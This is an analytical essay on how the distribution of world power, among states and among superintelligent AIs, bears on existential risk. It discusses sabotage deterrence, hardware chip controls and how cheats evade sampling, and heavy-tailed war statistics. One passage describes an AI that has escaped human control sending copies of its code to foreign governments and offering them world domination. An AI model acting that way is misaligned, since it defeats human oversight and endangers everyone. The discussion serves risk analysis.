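The most serious doubt is whether states would carry out the threat. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine either China or the United States going to war with a nuclear-armed rival over seemingly harmless research. They cite Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney's 2025 critique, *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, and work by Zachary Burdette and Hiwot Demelash for the research organization RAND. Officials may also dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until it is too late to stop. Rendall and colleagues acknowledge that a government might accept the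 risk, as the United States did in the Cuban missile crisis, especially if it could see that a rival's AI was improving itself very quickly.

The comparison with nuclear weapons is also imperfect. A nuclear explosion is unmistakable, and the victim can retaliate afterward, but AI sabotage has to come before the project succeeds, when the evidence is ambiguous. A government may wait too long, or it may attack a harmless project. The risk of a mistaken attack grows with the number of AI powers, because any one of them can decide to act. If five rivals each had an independent 10 percent chance of attacking a safe project because they mistook it for a bid for dominance, the chance of at least one attack would be 41 percent. Finally, the strategy depends on large, visible data centers. Rendall and colleagues expect better algorithms eventually to let people build superintelligence on widely available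 hardware, which would leave saboteurs without a clear target.

### Would several AI powers protect people?

A balance among AIs could last without benefiting people. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein nevertheless think that several superintelligences would probably be safer for humanity than one. In their thought experiment, each new AI has a 10 percent chance of sharing human values. If one AI rules, it has a 10 percent chance of being friendly to people. If there are many, about a tenth will be friendly, and people could join a coalition with them as small states join alliances today.

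The comparison depends on how many friendly AIs people would need. The table assumes that each AI's goals are independent of the others'.

| World | Chance that people have enough friendly AIs |
|---|---|
| One AI | 10% |
| Ten AIs, one friendly AI is enough | 65% |
| Ten AIs, people need at least two | 26% |
| Ten AIs, people need at least three | 7% |

Ten AIs are safer than one only if two friendly ones can protect people from the other eight, which would require defense to be fairly easy. The AIs' goals also may not be independent. If every developer used the same flawed training method, all ten might turn out alike, and the chance of having friendly ones would fall back toward 10 percent. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein also concede that long wars between AIs could kill human bystanders.

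*Some Economics of Artificial Super Intelligence* gives a reason why even unfriendly AIs might spare people. If several AIs compete, people can flee from one that takes too much, which limits how much any of them will take. An AI without rivals would also have some reason for restraint, because it would benefit from whatever people produced. Both reasons would probably weaken if AIs could do all useful work, since people would then have little worth taking or preserving.

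Millidge thinks the main advantage of having many AIs is the chance to correct mistakes. Developers could study the faults of early AIs and improve later ones, whereas with a singleton they would have to get the goals right on the first attempt. But competition may favor AIs that spend nothing on people. Suppose two AIs start out the same size. One puts everything into expansion and grows by 10 percent a year, while the other uses part of its resources to help people and grows by 9 percent. After a century, the helpful AI has 29 percent of their combined resources. If the growth rates are 100 and 90 percent instead, it has less than 1 percent. The faster AI economies grow, the sooner common rules would have to limit this kind of competition.

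Rivalry between states could also help an AI that had escaped human control. Rendall and colleagues warn that such an AI might become the top authority in a new hierarchy, which neither side in the race intended. They quote Lukas Gloor's suggestion that it could send copies of its code to foreign governments that have little to lose, and promise to help them dominate the world. Like Qin, it might then make separate offers to states that would be safer acting together.

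### Can institutions restrain AI without a single ruler?

Daniel Deudney's *Bounding Power*, part of a revival of classical political theory (Inoguchi 2008), offers a middle position between a singleton and an unregulated balance. Deudney argues that people are insecure both under anarchy and under a ruler nobody can check, and that a constitution can avoid both by making power holders restrain one another. One of his examples is the early United States, whose member states kept their own militias inside a union with divided powers. That arrangement lasted about seventy years, until the Civil War.

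In a 2024 essay, Deudney and Devanshu Singh applied this tradition to the problem of controlling superintelligence, which they wrote "would have the powers that humans have traditionally ascribed to gods and God". Katzke and Futerman draw on the essay to question whether any institution could limit such power. *By Strong Default, ASI Will End Liberal Democracy* warns, for example, that if the head of a government superintelligence program attempted a snap coup, the AI could defeat any troops the president sent to stop it.

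This objection is strong against restraints that depend on someone stepping in later, but weaker against dividing control from the start so that no official could direct the AI alone. That division would still have to survive rapid change in the AI itself, and none of Deudney's historical examples involved that kind of change.

Controls built into computer chips might help. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, propose adding a small, tamper-resistant processor to each advanced AI chip. It could let outsiders verify what the chip had been doing, or block uses that broke an agreed rule. They list guaranteeing the balance of power and national sovereignty among the possible applications. For example, two rivals might agree to limit how much computing power each uses to train new models, and the chips could enforce the limit.

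Rivals would need to trust the device, which could contain a hidden weakness. Aarne and Petrie suggest that every chip could contain two processors, one designed by each bloc. The chip would lock if the processors' outputs disagreed, so neither bloc could secretly cheat through its own component. Countries outside the blocs could rely on the device unless they expected the two blocs to conspire. The design works best with only two blocs, and it might raise the extra cost from about 5 percent to 10 percent of the price of a chip.

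Governments would also have to watch for secret chip factories, stockpiles of older chips and tampering. Aarne and Petrie propose testing one in every thousand finished devices at random. If a cheat slipped 1,000 altered chips into production, the tests would have a 63 percent chance of including at least one. With 100 altered chips the chance falls to about 10 percent, and with one it is 0.1 percent. Training a powerful model in secret would require many altered chips, but a thief might need only one to extract someone else's model. Such a theft could narrow the gap between the AI powers, but it could also give the model to people who had never accepted the rules.

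## How much should this evidence change an estimate of existential risk?

Research on polarity is mostly about wars, while existential risk is about whether humanity survives with its prospects intact. Four links connect the two: the distribution of power has to change how often wars begin, some of those wars have to be between great powers, some great-power wars have to become unprecedented catastrophes, and a few of those catastrophes have to end humanity. The risk is the product of all four, so an error in any link carries through to the result.

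| Link | What the record contains | What it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Polarity changes the rate of war | One multipolar, one bipolar and one unipolar period since 1816, by the usual classification | Conflicting findings |
| Some wars set great powers against one another | About two such wars a century for five hundred years | A base rate, mostly from before nuclear weapons |
| Some great-power wars become catastrophes | World War II, which killed about 66 million people, or roughly 3 percent of humanity | Extrapolation from smaller wars |
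| A few catastrophes end humanity | No cases | Models and judgment |

The base rate and the death toll come from *Great power conflict*, a profile published by the career-advice organization 80,000 Hours. *Great power conflict* puts the chance of a great-power war before 2050 at about one in three. Its best guess for the chance that war directly causes an existential catastrophe in the next century is between 0.05 and 2 percent. That range spans a factor of forty, largely because there is no direct data on the last two links.

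### Why a few wars account for most of the deaths

War deaths are heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme cases are far more common than a bell curve would allow and make up much of the total. The Correlates of War data list 95 wars between states from 1823 to 2003. *Escalation dynamics and the severity of wars* (Clauset, Walter and colleagues, 2025) gives the median as 7,900 battle deaths, compared with 16.6 million for World War II. The smaller half of the wars therefore killed at most about 380,000 soldiers, or 2.3% of the World War II figure.

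Aaron Clauset (2019), in *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars*, found that a power law describes the larger wars well. This means that each tenfold increase in size makes wars rarer by the same factor, about 3.4 by his estimate. Because each of the larger wars kills about ten times as many people, the total killed nearly triples with each tenfold increase. The table applies his curve to 1,000 hypothetical wars that each kill at least 10,000 soldiers.

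| Battle deaths in each war | Wars | Combined deaths | Share of deaths in the table |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 to 100,000 | 705 | 22 million | 3% |
| 100,000 to 1 million | 208 | 65 million | 8% |
| 1 million to 10 million | 61 | 192 million | 23% |
| 10 million to 100 million | 18 | 566 million | 67% |

The other eight wars would be even larger. *Forecasting* (2020), a survey of forecasting methods, cites work by Pasquale Cirillo and Nassim Taleb that suggests the average size of a war may be mathematically infinite. No war can kill more people than exist, but the result means the average of past wars is a poor guide to future ones.

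Wars can therefore become less frequent while the risk of an extremely deadly one rises. Suppose a change in polarity halved the number of wars but also lowered the exponent of Clauset's power law from 1.53 to 1.43, a shift not much larger than his standard error of 0.07. Wars that killed more than 10 million soldiers would be about as frequent as before, and wars that killed more than 100 million would be about 30 percent more frequent. In Wayman's figures, small and large wars also changed in opposite directions, with small wars breaking out more often when power was concentrated and large ones less often.

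Clauset and colleagues also studied how wars become large, using yearly battle deaths from 1946 to 2008. The largest conflicts grew mainly because the fighting intensified, and duration accounted for only about 15 percent of the variation in size. From one year to the next, a tenfold rise in deaths was about as likely as a tenfold fall. The largest civil wars tended to calm down, but wars between states kept a persistent risk of escalating, though the yearly data on these came from only 18 conflicts. Polarity might also affect how wars grow, for example if a dominant state can stop a war that has already begun, but most tests of polarity have looked at how often wars start or how large they became.

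### How long must a peace last to count as a trend?

In *Trends and fluctuations in the severity of interstate wars*, Clauset (2018) asked whether the small number of large wars since 1945 reflects a real change or chance. He simulated many histories in which wars began in the same years as the real ones, but gave each war a size picked at random from the whole record. He defined large wars as the top quarter by battle deaths, those with at least 26,625. There were 19 such wars from 1823 to 1939, or one every 6.2 years, and five from 1940 to 2003, or one every 12.8 years.

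About 62 percent of the simulated histories contained a stretch at least as long and as quiet as the one after 1940. Clauset calculated that the postwar pattern would have to continue for about another hundred years to meet the usual statistical standard for a real change, and only a few decades less if there were no large wars after 2003. In Nautilus' *Why our postwar long peace is fragile*, he gave a range of 100 to 140 years and said that a model with information about who fought, where and why might shorten it. A unipolar period of 36 years at most is far too short to pass that test.

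But this standard is stricter than an estimate of risk requires. The 62 percent is the chance of a quiet stretch somewhere in the 181-year record. Someone who already had a reason to expect a change around 1945, such as the invention of nuclear weapons, would ask how likely a quiet stretch was in those particular years. At the average rate for the whole record, 24 large wars in 181 years, the chance of five or fewer in the 64 years from 1940 is about 15 percent. The rate of large wars could also have halved and gone undetected for more than a century, so failing to detect a change doesn't show that there was none. Clauset allows for a real change, but not a dramatic one.

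Other researchers do find a change, depending on how they measure war. Van Weezel (2020), in *Decline of war or end of positive check?*, found no decline in the number of battle deaths but a likely decline from 1947 onward after dividing by world population. *Hemoclysm Working Paper* lists three other studies that found a change in the size of wars at about 1950. Clauset objects that dividing by world population assumes that doubling Canada's population would make a war in Yemen deadlier. The share of humanity killed is still the right outcome to follow if the concern is extinction. But that share can fall because the population grows, so a lower share does not show that governments have become better at keeping wars small.

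### Starting wars and escalating them

In *Only the Dead*, the political scientist Bear Braumoeller (2021) responded to the psychologist Steven Pinker's argument that violence of all kinds was in decline. He examined separately how often conflicts begin and how far they escalate. He found that states started conflicts at a rising rate for nearly two centuries, and that the rate dropped only after the Cold War. The timing fits the view that American dominance reduced conflict, but this is one drop that coincided with one change in polarity. He found no similar drop in escalation, and told 80,000 Hours that he had looked for something hopeful to say about it and given up. He added that scholars study how wars start but have hardly studied why some grow so large.

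Braumoeller attributed the changes to international orders, shared expectations about behavior that help countries work together. In a 2022 article quoted by Social Science Space, he wrote that war is uncommon within a single order and that conflict often comes from "frictions between international orders". If he is right, counting orders may be more useful than counting poles. Europe after 1815 had five great powers in one order, while the Cold War had two great powers and two rival orders. A hegemon might then keep the peace within its order and still fight states outside it, much as Monteiro's theory predicts.

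Reiter (2020), in *Only the Dead and the Future of War*, accepted that wars between states had become neither more nor less frequent overall since 1816. His own data include wars since 1945 that the Correlates of War list leaves out, such as the 1961 war between France and Tunisia. But he was more hopeful about the future, citing trade, democracy, international institutions and American mediation between India and Pakistan. He also noted that there had been no war between states since 2003, with the arguable exception of Russia and Ukraine, but Azerbaijan and Armenia went to war two months after he published the essay.

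The economist Michael Spagat found Braumoeller convincing on how often conflicts begin but not on how large they become. Braumoeller failed to find a difference between the curves for wars before and after World War II, then treated them as identical. He also extended his curve to wars hundreds of times larger than any in the data.

Using that extension, Braumoeller estimated that any given war has a 1 in 200 chance of killing at least twice as many soldiers as World War II, and a 3 in 10,000 chance of killing at least eight billion, which would mean human extinction. Such estimates depend heavily on the choice of curve. *Can a war cause human extinction?*, an analysis on the Effective Altruism Forum, fits 111 types of curve to the deadliest tenth of the years from 1816 to 2014, measured by the share of humanity killed as combatants. A power law gave an annual extinction risk of about 1 in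 8,000, while the analysis's preferred estimate, based on the hundred best fits, was about 6 in 100 trillion.

These estimates differ by a factor of about two billion, although the curves fit the observed years almost equally well. Even in the worst of those years, only 0.15 percent of humanity died as combatants, so each curve extrapolates several hundredfold beyond the data. Clauset said of the analysis that "these calculations are fun, but they are not science". The data also include no war in which both sides used nuclear weapons, which is one of the most likely ways for a war to exceed the historical range.

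### Updating on 36 quiet years

Evidence on how often wars occur can still change an estimate, and we can calculate by how much. No two states on the Correlates of War list of major powers fought a war against each other from 1990 to 2025. The table compares the hypothesis that unipolarity had no effect on the rate of great-power war in those 36 years with the hypothesis that it cut the rate to a fifth. If wars begin at random at an average rate of r a year, the chance of none in 36 years is e^(−36r). The ratio in the table is this chance under the second hypothesis divided by the chance under the first, and the last column applies this ratio to someone who initially thought the two hypotheses equally likely.

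| Rate of great-power war without any effect | Chance of 36 quiet years if there is no effect | Chance if the rate is cut to a fifth | Ratio | Updated belief in the effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One in 80 years | 0.64 | 0.91 | 1.4 | 59% |
| One in 50 years | 0.49 | 0.87 | 1.8 | 64% |
| One in 15 years | 0.09 | 0.62 | 6.8 | 87% |

These baselines are illustrative. The middle one is the average for the past five centuries, and nobody knows what the rate would have been after 1990 without American dominance. The dates of unipolarity matter less than the baseline. If unipolarity ended in 2017, the ratio falls from 1.4 to 1.3 in the top row and from 6.8 to 4.5 in the bottom row.

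The right baseline depends mostly on how much credit nuclear deterrence deserves. Someone who thinks nuclear weapons had already made great-power war rare should use a low rate, and will then learn little from the quiet years. Someone who gives them no credit might use a rate of one war in 15 years, but then has to explain why the bipolar world also went 36 years without a great-power war, from 1954 to 1989.

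The next table covers both periods. It starts from a rate of one war in 15 years and assumes that each cause, when present, cuts the rate to a fifth.

| Explanation | Rate, 1954–1989 | Rate, 1990–2025 | Chance of no great-power war in all 72 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither has any effect | 1 in 15 years | 1 in 15 years | 0.8% |
| Unipolarity alone | 1 in 15 years | 1 in 75 years | 6% |
| Nuclear weapons alone | 1 in 75 years | 1 in 75 years | 38% |
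| Both | 1 in 75 years | 1 in 375 years | 56% |

Unipolarity alone fits the record about seven times better than no effect, and nuclear weapons alone fit it about seven times better than unipolarity alone. Adding unipolarity to an explanation that already includes nuclear weapons improves the fit by a factor of only 1.5. The comparison somewhat favors nuclear weapons because it begins just after the Korean War. If it began in 1946 and included that war, nuclear weapons would fit only about twice as well as unipolarity. Trade, democracy and international institutions also spread after 1945, and replacing nuclear weapons with any of them would give the same numbers.

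The effect on existential risk is smaller than the ratios suggest. Suppose that if unipolarity makes no difference, the risk from war over a century is 2 percent, 80,000 Hours' highest figure. Someone who thinks the two hypotheses in the first table are equally likely would then expect a risk of 1.2 percent under a century of unipolarity. After the 36 quiet years, that falls to about 1.1 percent with the lowest baseline or 0.6 percent with the highest. With 80,000 Hours' lowest figure, the reductions would be a fortieth as large. Ord's estimate for all causes was one in six, so even the largest of these changes is small by comparison. All of them depend on the assumption that fewer great-power wars would mean proportionally fewer catastrophic ones, which heavy-tailed data cannot confirm.

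Polarity may affect existential risk more through rivalry short of war than through war itself. 80,000 Hours, like Jebari and Adler, regards international tension as a risk in itself, partly because it makes cooperation harder. In 2022, China withdrew from climate talks with the United States over Taiwan, and Russia's delegation reportedly hampered efforts to strengthen the treaty against biological weapons. A dominant state might calm such disputes or provoke them, but none of the tests of polarity measured this effect.

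### The case nobody has observed

History includes one unipolar period but no global singleton, so it contains no evidence about how often singletons go permanently wrong. If one person put that chance at 1 percent and another at 30 percent, data on past wars would not bring their estimates closer together, because the data would be equally likely under either estimate.

The disagreement matters because a singleton has to prevent more risk than it adds. By 80,000 Hours' highest figure, a singleton that removed just the direct risk from war would reduce total risk only if its own chance of going permanently wrong were below about 2 percent. If it removed every danger in Ord's estimate, the limit would be about 17 percent.

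The nearest substitutes for a singleton are the few empires that had no rivals within their own systems. Laplace's rule of succession estimates a probability from few cases by adding one to the number of failures and dividing by the number of cases plus two. With no cases it gives 50 percent, which reflects only ignorance. All nine dynasties that ruled a unified China fell within three centuries. If each is as informative as a real singleton would be, the estimated chance that a singleton would collapse within three centuries is 10/11, or 91 percent. If each counts as only a tenth of a case, because no dynasty ruled the whole planet or had modern technology, the chance is 66 percent. The estimate depends on how much weight the dynasties get, and there is no data for choosing that weight.

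Collapse may also be the wrong kind of failure to count. The worst singleton would be one that never ended, and all nine dynasties ended. We can't take reassurance from the fact that none of them destroyed humanity, because they had no weapons that could do it and most of the world's people lived beyond their reach.
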